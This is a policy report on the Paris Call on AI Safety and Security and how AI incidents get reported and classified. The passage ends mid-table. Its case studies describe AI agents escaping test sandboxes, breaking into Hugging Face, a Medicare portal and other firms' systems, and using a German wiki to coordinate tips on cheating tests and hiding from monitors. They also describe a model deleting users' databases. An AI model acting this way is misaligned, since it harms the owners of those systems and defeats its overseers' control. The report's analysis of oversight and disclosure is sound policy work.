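# The Paris Call on AI Safety and Security (November 2026): Incident Reporting and the Division of Responsibility

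## What the Paris Call is and who signed it

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security is a political declaration on the most capable artificial intelligence models. Governments and AI companies signed it on 9 November 2026 at a meeting hosted by French President Emmanuel Macron at the Élysée Palace in Paris. It is about a thousand words long and contains three commitments. The signatories commit to building a common framework for evaluating advanced models, affirm that every actor in the AI "ecosystem" is responsible according to its role, and promise to share information about incidents and early warnings.

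Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. The declaration uses the term throughout but doesn't define it. A developer is the company that trains a model. EU law uses "provider" for whoever places a model or system on the market, which may be a different firm. The signatories use "policy makers" to mean the governments among them. The AI Office is the European Commission body that supervises general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act. It has no role in the Paris Call, but it can require from developers some of what the signatories only promise.

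### The meeting and what led to it

The Élysée's *Communiqué : réunion IA et sécurité* (2026) lists the participants. Macron brought together the leaders of eight states (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom), the US Treasury Secretary, and representatives of the United Nations and the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy economies. The heads of seven AI companies took part, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Arthur Mensch of the French developer Mistral AI. Deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio and other researchers also took part, along with people from civil society.

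Many of the participants attended remotely. Altman, Amodei and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined by video, according to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026), published by The Next Web. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, also joined what *PM call with President Macron of France* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) describes as a call. Macron put the total at about fifty participants, in Paris and by video. The meeting took place on the opening day of the Paris Peace Forum, where AI was already a main topic.

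The Élysée presents the gathering as a continuation of talks on 17 June, when government leaders met the heads of AI laboratories at the G7 summit in Évian. Jean-Noël Barrot, the French foreign minister, recounts incidents from the summer between the two meetings in *Les Nations unies face aux puissances de l'intelligence artificielle* (2026). Between 9 and 13 July, OpenAI models got past the barriers meant to keep them off the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a Franco-American platform for sharing AI models, to steal the answers to an exercise they had to solve. Several versions of Anthropic's Claude, which also should have had no internet access, then entered a company's infrastructure without authorisation and tried to release malicious code under false identities. France held the presidency of the UN Security Council in September and used it to call a meeting on AI, to which Barrot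 summoned Altman, Amodei and the head of Hugging Face, Clément Delangue. All three companies signed the Paris Call less than seven weeks later.

### The three commitments

Policy makers, researchers and developers commit to a common framework for testing frontier models and managing their risks. They single out misuse, including in cyberattacks and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and the risks of growing autonomy or misalignment. A misaligned model pursues aims its developers did not intend. They agree to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a shared public repository, which could hold benchmarking tools, stress-test results and protocols for red-teaming (attacking a model on purpose to find its weaknesses).

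In the commitment on responsibility, all signatories promise to comply with safety standards that national authorities establish or recognise, with evaluations by independent third parties. Governments also accept that the law should make clear who is responsible for large-scale damage. Developers also promise to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks, and to build in ways to shut a model down, including during training and internal use.

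The reporting commitment covers information sharing and rapid alert systems for serious cyber incidents, "AI control incidents" and signs that serious harm may follow. The signatories do not define "AI control incidents", which here means events in which an AI system acts outside the limits its operators set. Governments also commit to offer confidential channels for whistleblowers.

### Two lists of signatories

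Official sources differ on who signed. The title also varies: the Élysée used *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), while the Dutch government called it a "Paris Declaration". The important differences are between the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), dated 9 November, and Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), which the Dutch government published the next morning.

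| | Prime Minister of Canada, 9 November | Government.nl, 10 November |
|---|---|---|
| States | Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Netherlands, Norway | The same six, with Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom |
| Companies | OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Cohere, Hugging Face, Black Forest Labs, Synthesia, Domyn, Sakana AI | The same without Sakana AI |
| Civil society | LawZero, SaferAI, AI Safety Connect, Ifri | None |
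| Areas where the signatories see an urgent need for results | Transparency, incident reporting, risk management | The same, with verification |

The nine states on the Dutch list are France and the eight countries whose leaders took part in the meeting. Both pages give 9 November as the date of signature, so Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom either signed late that day or joined afterwards under the original date. The British account of the call, published that afternoon, does not mention signing anything. Stanciuc, reporting on the evening of 10 November, still counted six countries and ten companies. The Canadian government notes that the statement remains open to new endorsements and that the text is being updated, so any count of signatories holds only for the date it was made.

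Sakana AI, a Tokyo company, is the only name on the Canadian list that is missing from the Dutch one. The Élysée says the company's leadership took part in the meeting. Neither government explains the difference. Sakana AI may have withdrawn, or the Dutch list may correct a clerical error in the Canadian one.

The Dutch list may leave out the four civil society organisations because it has room only for heads of state and government and chief executives. The four were LawZero, Bengio's AI safety organisation; SaferAI and AI Safety Connect, which also work on AI safety; and Ifri, a French institute for international relations. Researchers are among the parties who "are committed" to common evaluation and to information sharing, but the Dutch list shows no research organisation as a signatory.

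In diplomacy, "verification" means checking that the parties do what they promised, as inspectors do under arms control agreements. The addition of the word suggests that somebody in the talks wanted more than statements of good faith. The Élysée version, also dated 9 November, already includes it. The word appears only in the sentence on areas of consensus, and none of the three commitments contains a verification procedure. The nearest equivalent is the promise of independent evaluation.

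The declaration's most specific promises apply to "developers of frontier models", a description that seems to fit only some of the corporate signatories. Anthropic and OpenAI clearly qualify, and Microsoft and Mistral AI arguably do. Black Forest Labs is known for image generators and Synthesia for synthetic video, while Hugging Face mainly hosts models that others have trained. These three companies' signatures matter for other parts of the text, such as the passage on people who remove safeguards from openly available models, but they add little to the number of signatories that would have a frontier incident to report.

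### Who stayed away

The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the Paris Call. The American position is the most curious, because Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the discussions.

These gaps matter more for the reporting commitment than for the others. A common evaluation method can start with a few participants and spread, but a warning system works only for the incidents its members see. Without Google, it may miss incidents involving models that compete directly with those of OpenAI and Anthropic. The most important developers on the list, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, are also American, and the US government is not among the policy makers who promised to set up channels, protect whistleblowers and clarify the law.

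The European Commission is also absent from both lists, although three of the nine states (Finland, France and the Netherlands) belong to the EU. The Commission already receives incident reports under binding law through its AI Office. Its president had signed a similar declaration in September, so a lack of interest in such declarations does not explain its absence.

### The earlier texts

The signatories name five earlier efforts on which they build:

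- The Hiroshima process, which the G7 countries began in 2023 under Japan's presidency, produced guiding principles and a voluntary code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI.
- In the Frontier AI Safety Commitments of the Seoul summit in May 2024, companies (Google and Meta among them) promised to publish how they would handle severe risks and to set thresholds beyond which they would consider a risk intolerable.
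- The G7 meeting at Évian on 17 June 2026 brought government leaders and the heads of AI laboratories together.
- The UN Security Council meeting of 23 September 2026 dealt with the consequences of AI for international peace and security.
- The "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models" is an appeal of 21 September 2026, which the Norwegian prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and the Finnish president, Alexander Stubb, head as signatories.

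That last item is the September appeal that France did not sign. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) carries signatures from twenty countries and from Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, but not from Macron. Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA*, published two days later, remarked that France's absence was conspicuous beside Germany, Spain and the Netherlands, and noted that Japan and the United Kingdom had not signed either. It also cautioned against reading a missing signature as opposition, which seems right in hindsight, since all three countries later signed a declaration that cites the appeal with approval. France was preparing its own Security Council meeting that week and may have preferred to lead a separate effort, but this is a guess.

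The September appeal was more ambitious than the Paris Call. The September signatories asked for mandatory testing before a model's release. They also wanted UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states "when capability thresholds are crossed". In Paris the governments and companies agreed only to explore whether a cooperation mechanism on reporting would help, and what its scope could be. The softer text did not attract more governments. Only five of the twenty September countries appear on the Dutch list of Paris signatories (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway). The Paris Call did gain companies, none of which had signed the September appeal.

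### What the signatures are worth

The Dutch foreign ministry accurately lists the Paris Call as a "diplomatic statement". A treaty is an agreement by which states intend to bind themselves under international law, and it normally has clauses on ratification, entry into force and the settlement of disputes. The Paris Call has none of these, and half of its signatories are companies, which cannot conclude treaties. A developer that ignored its promises would not break any law merely by doing so.

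The declaration also lacks the follow-up mechanisms that some non-binding agreements have. It names no secretariat to collect reports or press signatories that fall behind, sets no timetable or date for the next meeting, and provides no sanction, such as expulsion or publishing a list of those who fell behind. The shared repository has no host. The closest thing to an institution is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, an existing network whose role in making evaluations comparable the signatories "recognize" without giving it a task. The signatories promise "strict compliance with rigorous safety standards", but these are the standards that national authorities establish or recognise, so the promise has no effect in a country until such standards exist there.

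This is the basis for the best-known criticism of the Call. The Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA (CeSIA), a French AI safety group, considers that the Call lacks teeth, as Stanciuc reported the day after the signing. Stanciuc also reported that it sets no shared risk limits, meaning common thresholds of capability or danger at which every developer would have to stop or take extra precautions. The Call's wording supports both criticisms. For example, developers promise to be able to switch a model off, but the declaration does not specify when they must do so. Under the Seoul commitments of 2024, each company was to set its own thresholds, and two further years of summits have not produced a common limit.

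Supporters present the voluntary text as an early step towards regulation. Macron stressed that he had obtained commitments "from all" on independent evaluation, on sharing alerts after serious incidents and on the responsibility of developers. Barrot, writing in *Les Nations unies* ten days before the signing, described the Security Council meeting as the first stage of an international effort at regulation that he thought would take time but was irreversible. On this reasoning, a voluntary text is worth having because it can be agreed quickly, in this case less than five months after Évian, and because companies can join it. Governments and laboratories now also share some loosely defined terms, which a later law or treaty could make more precise.

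Barrot's own account contains the best evidence against relying on promises. He points out that OpenAI and Anthropic had already committed to making their models more secure when the summer's incidents happened, and adds that it would be naive to think governments know of every incident. A voluntary declaration can keep governments better informed only if companies choose to report events that embarrass them, and the Paris Call gives them no new legal reason to do so. It might still change their behaviour through concern for reputation, since a developer that has publicly promised to share warnings will find a concealed incident harder to explain. But that pressure is weak when the public has no way of learning about the concealment.

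Whether the sequence continues depends largely on Britain, which takes over the presidency of the G20, the group of major economies, in 2027. On 30 November, the Prime Minister's Office announced in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) that Burnham wants the G20 to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI. One of its four proposed guardrails is that developers be open about what they know and report incidents quickly. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, is due to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. One advantage of the G20 over the Élysée meeting is that the United States and China are both members. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) treats the British plan as dependent on their participation.

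## Which events should be reported

The signatories of the Paris Declaration on AI safety and security want to share information about "serious cyber and AI control incidents" and "other material precursor signals of serious harm". Five cases from 2026 are a good test of that wording. In each case, AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own, using tools such as a web browser) entered or altered other people's computer systems. The agents were being trained or tested, and none was working for a customer.

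### How the cases came to light

Hugging Face discovered a break-in on its own. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes an intrusion that autonomous AI agents carried out from end to end. The company had informed law enforcement but did not know whose model powered the agents. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) announced that the models were its own, one of them unreleased, and that it had been testing their hacking skills with some safeguards switched off. OpenAI's security staff had received an alert on 19 July and made the connection with Hugging Face the next day.

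Some OpenAI employees had seen signs of trouble much earlier. In late May, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal team observed an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet when they should not have. When the security team opened an incident on 5 July, after an outage, the people leading the response did not know about the message board. Staff made repairs and restarted the evaluations, and the break-in at Hugging Face followed within days. An agreement on external reporting would not by itself solve this failure to pass a warning between two teams in the same company.

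The scale of the attack emerged later still. On 26 August, two employees of METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety laboratory, published a review after working at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that roughly 700 agents had attacked Hugging Face, where earlier accounts had assumed one or two, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). The review covered events only up to 13 July, so it left out most of a separate break-in at one of OpenAI's own research clusters, which went on until 19 July.

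In the Australian case, an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance, and OpenAI knew about the breach for about a month before it told anyone affected. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the sequence from emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament. On 19 June, Australian time, an internal agent researching medical spending got into the portal and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI's security team had documented the event by 12 August, after reviewing billions of training and evaluation runs. On 10 September, OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address for tips from the public. Staff there saw the email the following afternoon and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after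 the email.

The Australian government disclosed the breach on 24 September, as Coker (2026) reported in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese described it in a speech at the United Nations and complained to Sam Altman about the late notice, according to Hollingworth (2026) in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"*. OpenAI has since apologised. It admitted that it should have shared preliminary findings instead of waiting for its investigation to finish, according to Fischer and Presta (2026) in *AI Goes Off Script*.

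The German wiki case became public only because outsiders went looking. DseWiki is a largely dormant site for programmers that anyone can edit. From 24 May, OpenAI agents used it as a message board to exchange tips on cheating in tests and hiding from human monitors. A moderator noticed the odd pages on 2 June and started deleting them, according to a timeline by the software developer Simon Willison. The agents made about 13,000 edits in the week from 16 June and stopped on 22 June, apart from a final burst of edits in early July.

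Researchers connected with Nightingale, an AI safety non-profit, found the pages in late August. Reuters broke the story on 4 September in Seetharaman and Satter's *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*. Two people familiar with the matter told the reporters that OpenAI officials had known for weeks. Nolan's *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (2026) reports that the researchers suspect the company knew as early as June, because visitors with links to OpenAI came to the site shortly before the agents stopped their activity. OpenAI confirmed the case on 5 September but did not say when it had learned of it. It also filed a report with the European Commission, which would not say when it received the report, according to TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. Axios' *Researchers playing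 rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes how volunteers soon found more sites where agents had gathered.

Less is public about Google's case, in which its Gemini model broke into three companies during an outside laboratory's test. Fischer and Presta write that Google took nearly two months to tell the public, and did so only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment.

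Anthropic disclosed four incidents between 30 July and 9 September. Its staff had told Claude models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet, and they broke into real systems. One of them uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned because the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real, but it found no attempt at concealment.

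The delays in these cases differ in kind as well as in length:

| Case | Interval | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | OpenAI team sees early signs (late May) to OpenAI's announcement (21 July) | About 8 weeks |
| Hugging Face | Agents obtain Hugging Face credentials (10 July) to Hugging Face's disclosure (16 July) | 6 days |
| Hugging Face | Hugging Face's disclosure to OpenAI's announcement | 5 days |
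| Medicare portal | Breach (19 June) to OpenAI's internal record (by 12 August) | Up to 54 days |
| Medicare portal | Internal record to email to Services Australia (10 September) | At least 29 days |
| Medicare portal | Breach to public announcement (24 September) | 97 days |
| German wiki | First edits (24 May) to Reuters story (4 September) | 103 days |
| German wiki | Agents stop (22 June) to Reuters story | 74 days |
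| Gemini | Google's delay in telling the public | Nearly 2 months |
| Anthropic | First of the four disclosures (30 July) to the last (9 September) | 41 days |

A better reporting rule could have shortened only some of these intervals, because a rule that relies on the developer to notice incidents first doesn't cover those it hasn't noticed. OpenAI decided to let 29 days pass between its internal record and its email, and a duty to report would have applied to that decision. The 54 days before that passed mostly because OpenAI hadn't noticed the breach, which it discovered by going back through old runs. TNW makes the same point about the wiki, which neither OpenAI's monitoring nor the EU's AI Office uncovered.

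The public did not learn of any of these cases through mandatory reports. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief of 18 September 2026 from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, reports that people learned of recent incidents through independent research and through disclosures by AI firms, by the companies that agents had breached, and by government evaluators.

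### Harm, hazard, near miss and precursor signal

In ordinary speech all of these events are "incidents", but specialists use the word in at least two ways. In 2024 the OECD defined an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly harms people's health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. It defined an AI hazard as an event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to an incident.

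*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), a study that draws on reporting in safety-critical industries, defines an incident more broadly, as an event that caused real-world harm or a near miss that could have. A break-in that hurts nobody is therefore an incident under this definition but a hazard under the narrower one. The study found that no consensus definition had emerged by July 2025.

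A precursor signal can be an event, a test result, a pattern in the logs or something an employee noticed, as long as it came before the harm and made the harm more likely. A software vulnerability is a flaw in a program that an attacker, whether a person or a model, could exploit. Usually only the program's maker can repair it, and security researchers have long reported such flaws to the maker in private before publishing them.

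The Hugging Face case includes all of these. Running capable agents with reduced safeguards in a test environment that leaked was a hazard. The message board that a team saw in late May was a precursor signal. The agents exploited software flaws, which OpenAI reported to the software's maker separately from its public statements. The agents did harm at Hugging Face, where they obtained private data and credentials. The near miss was arguably at OpenAI itself, where agents gained full administrator access to a research cluster but the company found no effect on customer data or products.

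The Medicare case shows how an unhelpful label can delay a response. OpenAI wrote to Services Australia about a "security vulnerability", at an address for vulnerability reports, although its agent had already used the flaw to get in. The message did describe what the model had done, but the agency's security staff began by checking whether the vulnerability was genuine, and their chief alerted colleagues to "a potential vulnerability". If OpenAI had reported a break-in at a government system by an AI agent, the news would probably have reached the prime minister's office in fewer than nine days.

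### What the declaration's phrase covers

The word "other" in "and other material precursor signals of serious harm" implies that serious cyber and control incidents are precursor signals too. An event can therefore be a serious incident in the signatories' sense before it has done serious harm. This reading would include near misses, though one word is weak evidence in a text that several governments and companies drafted quickly. It is also unclear whether "serious" applies to AI control incidents or only to cyber incidents. It probably applies to both, since otherwise developers would have to share every trivial case of an agent ignoring an instruction.

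In the text that Government.nl published, the parties to the Paris Call are "committed" to information sharing in general, but they only "recognize the value" of strengthening existing arrangements for particular kinds of event. A developer could accept that an event is of a kind the text describes and still maintain that it never promised to report such events.

Seriousness can mean two things, and the cases rank differently under each. If it means damage, the Hugging Face breach is moderate, because the intrusion reached production systems but caused limited data loss and no injuries. The Medicare breach is milder, since OpenAI found no evidence that its agent had accessed patient records or personal information. The wiki case barely counts, because the agents took up some of a moderator's time on a site that few people used. Google's case involved three companies, and Anthropic's involved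 a malicious package in a public repository, where the possible damage was greater than any reported.

The ranking changes if seriousness is judged by what an event reveals about the models. The wiki case becomes one of the most important, because agents were coordinating with each other and evading people who tried to stop them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident*, adds that the agents were doing ordinary, harmless web searches. OpenAI could explain the Hugging Face breach as a by-product of testing hacking skills, but the agents in the wiki and Medicare cases had ordinary research tasks.

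OpenAI's update of 28 July shows how much the narrower meaning can leave out. The company wrote that it had not identified any other activity "at the level of severity or scale" of the Hugging Face breach. That could be true whether or not its staff knew about the wiki. OpenAI could have made the same statement without breaking a promise to share "serious" incidents.

"Control" raises a different difficulty, because judging whether a system has overstepped its operators' limits requires knowing what those limits were. In the Hugging Face incident this is easy, since OpenAI had meant to keep the agents off the internet. It is harder in the Medicare incident, where the agent was supposed to research medical spending and presumably nobody had thought to tell it not to break into a government portal. A developer that preferred not to report could argue that its agent had followed its instructions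 too eagerly, though sensible people would say that some limits don't need to be stated.

The Anthropic incidents are even harder to classify. The models were supposed to attack targets in a simulation, but a mistake by Anthropic gave them access to real ones. This could be considered a failure of the test environment rather than a loss of control. However, Anthropic judged the models' behaviour misaligned, a conclusion about how they reasoned that required an investigation. In Google's case, an outside laboratory was running the test, so it is unclear whose limits count.

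A test based on observable conduct would avoid some of this. It could define a control incident as any case in which an AI system gets into a computer that its operator has no permission to use. The Hugging Face, Medicare, Gemini and Anthropic cases would all qualify, and nobody would have to decide what a model intended. The wiki case would still be hard to classify, because DseWiki lets anyone edit it. Lukasz Olejnik, a researcher at King's College London, told Reuters that the agents' attempts to tamper with the site amounted to attempted hacking, but OpenAI disputed this.

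Legal researchers Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena object more generally to definitions that depend on contested facts. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026), they argue that loss of control and deception should be sufficient but not necessary to trigger a report, because people can often establish them only with information that the report is supposed to provide. They were criticizing US state laws, but the criticism applies equally to the declaration's undefined "AI control incidents."

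The signatories also leave open to whom a signal must be "material". In company law, information is material if a reasonable investor would consider it important, but the declaration has no equivalent of the investor. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, has suggested something close to one in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, which calls for "timely notification of actionable information to the right sets of actors". On that view, a signal is material if the recipient could act on it. What OpenAI's team saw in May would qualify if other developers could have used it to check their own test environments.

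Arnold and Llerena would instead ask whether the information is likely to change what the government or the public understands about the risks. They give three examples: unexpected information, signs of advanced capability in fields such as biology and cyber, and evidence that safety or security measures have failed. This is the better test for early warning, because a surprising result can matter before anybody knows what to do about it. It also demands more of the developer, which has to guess what would surprise an official. The May observation was a few odd messages among an enormous number of runs at the time, though it looks like an obvious warning today.

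### Aligning on classification

The signatories want to "align on incident classification", and the OECD's public monitor of AI incidents shows how widely classifications can differ even within one database. The monitor compiles news coverage with AI-generated summaries, which the OECD does not present as its official view. The OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Wiki for Covert Coordination* (2026) labels the wiki case an incident rather than a hazard, on the grounds that the agents harmed property and disrupted a virtual community. TNW looked at the same facts and found no demonstrated harm. Both assessments are defensible, and under the OECD's definitions the label depends on which is right.

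The database can also list the same incident more than once. The entry just mentioned dates the events to spring 2024. A second, the OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Programming Wiki to Evade Detection* (2026), dates their start to May 2023. Both years are wrong. A third, the OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Orchestrate Unauthorized Takeover of German Wiki* (2026), combines the wiki incident with the attack on Hugging Face. Counting entries would give three incidents when there were two, or possibly one.

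OpenAI and Mowshowitz disagree about whether the wiki and Hugging Face events were separate incidents. An OpenAI spokesperson told Reuters that the wiki had nothing to do with Hugging Face and would not have belonged in a report about it. Mowshowitz considers the wiki a missing part of the same incident, and thinks a naming habit the agents showed again in July began there. If the events were separate, the METR review had no reason to cover the wiki, but if they were connected, investigators spent six days on the later half of a longer episode.

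A shared severity scale would need more levels than the monitor's entries suggest. In July an OpenAI model deleted users' files and entire operational databases without their consent, and businesses lost data. The OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026) classifies the event as an "AI incident". The wiki incident has the same classification, although the harm there was spam that a moderator had to delete.

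Aligning reporting rules would therefore take more than a common vocabulary. The OECD's 2025 common reporting framework sets out 29 criteria for describing an AI incident, which would let a French and a Canadian official compare the same facts. But they could fill in every field identically and still disagree on whether the event was serious enough to report. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) identifies seven dimensions of design, two of which are the type of incident and the level of risk materialisation, or how far an event has moved from possibility towards actual harm. The Paris signatories would have to settle both, and agree on severity levels that depend on facts an outsider can check.

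They would also need a procedure for changing a classification. Hugging Face described a swarm of agents on 16 July, OpenAI identified the models on 21 July, and independent investigators established the number of attackers in late August. A first classification has to be based on what the reporter knows at the time. If revising it later looks like an admission of error, companies will wait until they are certain before they report. OpenAI apologised to Australia for making that mistake.

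OpenAI has started to classify events itself. TNW's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* reported that, after the wiki story, the company argued that the industry lacked a standard for disclosing misaligned behaviour and promised one of its own. On 16 September it published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, together with six reports on unexpected or concerning behaviour from the previous six months. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, also describe a new process for reporting safety issues inside the company, which might have helped with the observation in May. But the framework is voluntary, and if every developer writes its own, a rise in one company's count may only mean that it has a lower threshold than its competitors.

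Officials and companies from several countries could independently classify the same dozen past cases. This would take little effort and show how much disagreement remains. The 2026 cases would suit the exercise because the facts are mostly public and participants would disagree about how to classify the wiki case.

### The case for reporting near misses

GovAI wants reporting laws to reach further than the events that have already done serious harm. Its brief makes seven recommendations to policymakers in the EU and the US states:

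- Mandatory reporting should include near misses.
- It should also include incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use.
- Independent investigators should examine sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.
- There should be more reliable ways of attributing agents, so that people can tell whose agent has done something.
- The rules should specify which data frontier developers must preserve.
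- Governments should pilot safe harbours to encourage early and candid reports.
- Developers should make plans to fix failures, with follow-up to check that they have done so, and the lessons should reach the whole industry.

The recommendation on training and evaluation may matter most, because all five of the 2026 cases arose during training, evaluation or similar internal work. Attribution would have spared Hugging Face five days of not knowing who had attacked it, and the Nightingale researchers would not have had to infer OpenAI's involvement from user names, server logs and visits to the site. The rule on preserving data addresses a complaint by Peter Wildeford, an AI policy researcher, who compared the METR review to a plane crash inquiry in which the wreckage is already gone and the investigators have only days to read thousands of pages of logs.

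The argument for reporting near misses starts from the premise that people can prevent serious accidents only if they understand how AI systems fail. Arnold and Llerena add that developers know far more about the technology and its risks than governments do, and that if a law requires reports only after mass casualties or enormous damage, officials will mostly receive reports of events they have already seen on the news.

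The case for reporting near misses also depends on their having the same causes as serious accidents. If only luck separates the two, a harmless break-in is as instructive as a harmful one. The events at OpenAI support this up to a point. The message board of May and June was harmless to outsiders, but agents with a similar board attacked Hugging Face in July. The premise is weaker for the gravest risks. An agent cheats in a test because cheating improves its score, and it is uncertain how much this reveals about, for example, a model that helps to build a biological weapon. Near-miss reporting is most useful for failures that occur repeatedly in milder forms.

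Near misses are also worth reporting because, if they are much more common than accidents, people can learn from them sooner. Paper Notes, a website that summarises research, cites hospital figures from the 2025 study in which 82% of safety events cause no injury, 18% a minor one and fewer than 1% a serious one. It also gives an estimate that near misses are 300 times as frequent as harmful events, which does not match the hospital figures. The ratio evidently depends on what people count, and nobody has a reliable one for AI. Near misses plausibly outnumber accidents there too, and so many agents are running that even rare failures will recur.

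The last premise is that developers will not share enough of this information voluntarily. The record of 2026 is fairly strong evidence for this. OpenAI officials knew about the wiki for weeks before Reuters published the story. After the Hugging Face breach, Representative Pat Ryan and a colleague had asked the company whether it knew of similar cases, and Ryan says it refused to answer. Google spoke when a newspaper contacted it. Developers also have a structural reason to withhold information. Arnold and Llerena point out that a company that volunteers information attracts more scrutiny than a less cooperative competitor. Anthropic's disclosures show that some companies will accept this scrutiny, but a warning system cannot depend on their willingness to do so.

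If these premises hold, governments should require developers to report at least some near misses. Three objections affect how many they should have to report and in what detail.

The practical problem is the volume of reports. METR has documented dozens of incidents across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, and these are only the ones it could find. If every attempt to cheat in a test counted as a near miss, officials would receive far more reports than they could read and might miss the next incident like the one at Hugging Face. METR proposes a tiered system in which companies log all such incidents but investigate only the most serious in depth. Arnold and Llerena suggest periodic reports for most events, with anonymous and aggregated data where that is enough. For urgent cases, they would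 accept a brief notice first and a full account after the company has dealt with the problem. They also expect that some categories will no longer be worth reporting once people understand them well, and authorities could then stop asking for them.

These replies reduce the number of reports, but someone, usually the developer, still has to sort the events. The observation of late May would probably have gone into the log and stayed there. Periodic summaries offer some protection, because an official who reads several months of minor events together may see a pattern that one team missed. A summary at the end of June could have included the wiki, if the researchers are right that OpenAI had found it by then, but not the Medicare breach, which OpenAI had not yet discovered.

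A more troubling objection is that reporting duties could discourage developers from looking for problems. OpenAI learned of the Medicare breach because it searched its old runs, and a prime minister then publicly rebuked it. A company that had never searched would have had nothing to report or apologise for. Arnold and Llerena recognise this danger where a duty to report arises only from a risk assessment and the law sets no minimum standard for the assessment, because a company then gains by doing it badly or not at all. They would therefore set minimum requirements for the assessments.

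That reply is sound but incomplete. A minimum standard can require a company to run certain tests, but it is much harder to require the open-ended searching that turned up the Medicare breach. GovAI's recommendations on safe harbours and preserved data would help here. Safe harbours make it less risky for a company to find a problem, and preserved data makes it more likely that an outsider will later find the problem in the logs. Without such measures, a duty to report near misses might well lead the companies that most need to find problems to find fewer of them.

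The third objection is that a full account of how an agent broke into a system could show other attackers how to do the same, and may reveal trade secrets. The usual solution is to give different readers different versions. Arnold and Llerena want clear confidentiality rules for what companies tell the authorities, but they also value public scrutiny, because outside experts asked many of the best questions about the Hugging Face breach. The METR and Redwood review suggests that confidentiality and public scrutiny are compatible, since Wijk and colleagues state that OpenAI made no redactions important to their conclusions except those they note.

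Delaying some details can also help limit what attackers learn from a report. On 21 July OpenAI announced that its models had exploited a previously unknown flaw in third-party software, and that it had informed the maker. It named the product a week later. Readers of the first statement learned what kind of event had taken place, which is what an early warning needs to convey, while would-be attackers learned little.

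## Who should tell whom, and how quickly

The third commitment of the Paris Call has four sentences, and the promises in the first three weaken as they become more specific. In the text on Government.nl, the signatories first promise in general terms to share information. They then call the deployment of rapid alert systems "essential", without saying who would deploy them. On serious incidents and precursor signals, they only "recognize the value of strengthening existing reporting arrangements" and of looking into a possible mechanism for cooperation. In the last sentence, policy makers make a firmer promise and "commit to offer" whistleblowers confidential channels.

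The soft wording on incidents was probably deliberate, because the signatories made firmer promises elsewhere. For example, developers "commit to disclose" their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks. If a model breaks into somebody else's computers, a government may be better able to hold its developer to that clause than to the one on reporting, because the risk of the model doing it again is then known. But the clause sets no deadline and names no recipient, so a developer could satisfy it with a paragraph in the documentation of its next model.

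The signatories want information to move between companies and government, between governments, and between AI companies. None of these routes includes researchers, although they share the commitment. The owners of the systems that AI agents break into are also missing, unless they are AI companies. The Hiroshima principles of 2023 were broader. In the version from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, developers should work towards sharing information with civil society and academia as well as with industry and governments. Examples of what to share include evaluation reports, dangerous capabilities and attempts to get round safeguards. G7 ministers have reaffirmed the Hiroshima reporting framework, according to CADE's *G7 ministers back AI openness, synthetic content detection, and child online safety*, but companies use that framework to describe how they manage risks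 in general, not to send alerts.

### Seven parts of a working channel

A reporting channel needs at least seven things before anyone can rely on it. The declaration partly provides two of them and provides a third only for whistleblowers.

| Element | Question it settles | In the declaration |
|---|---|---|
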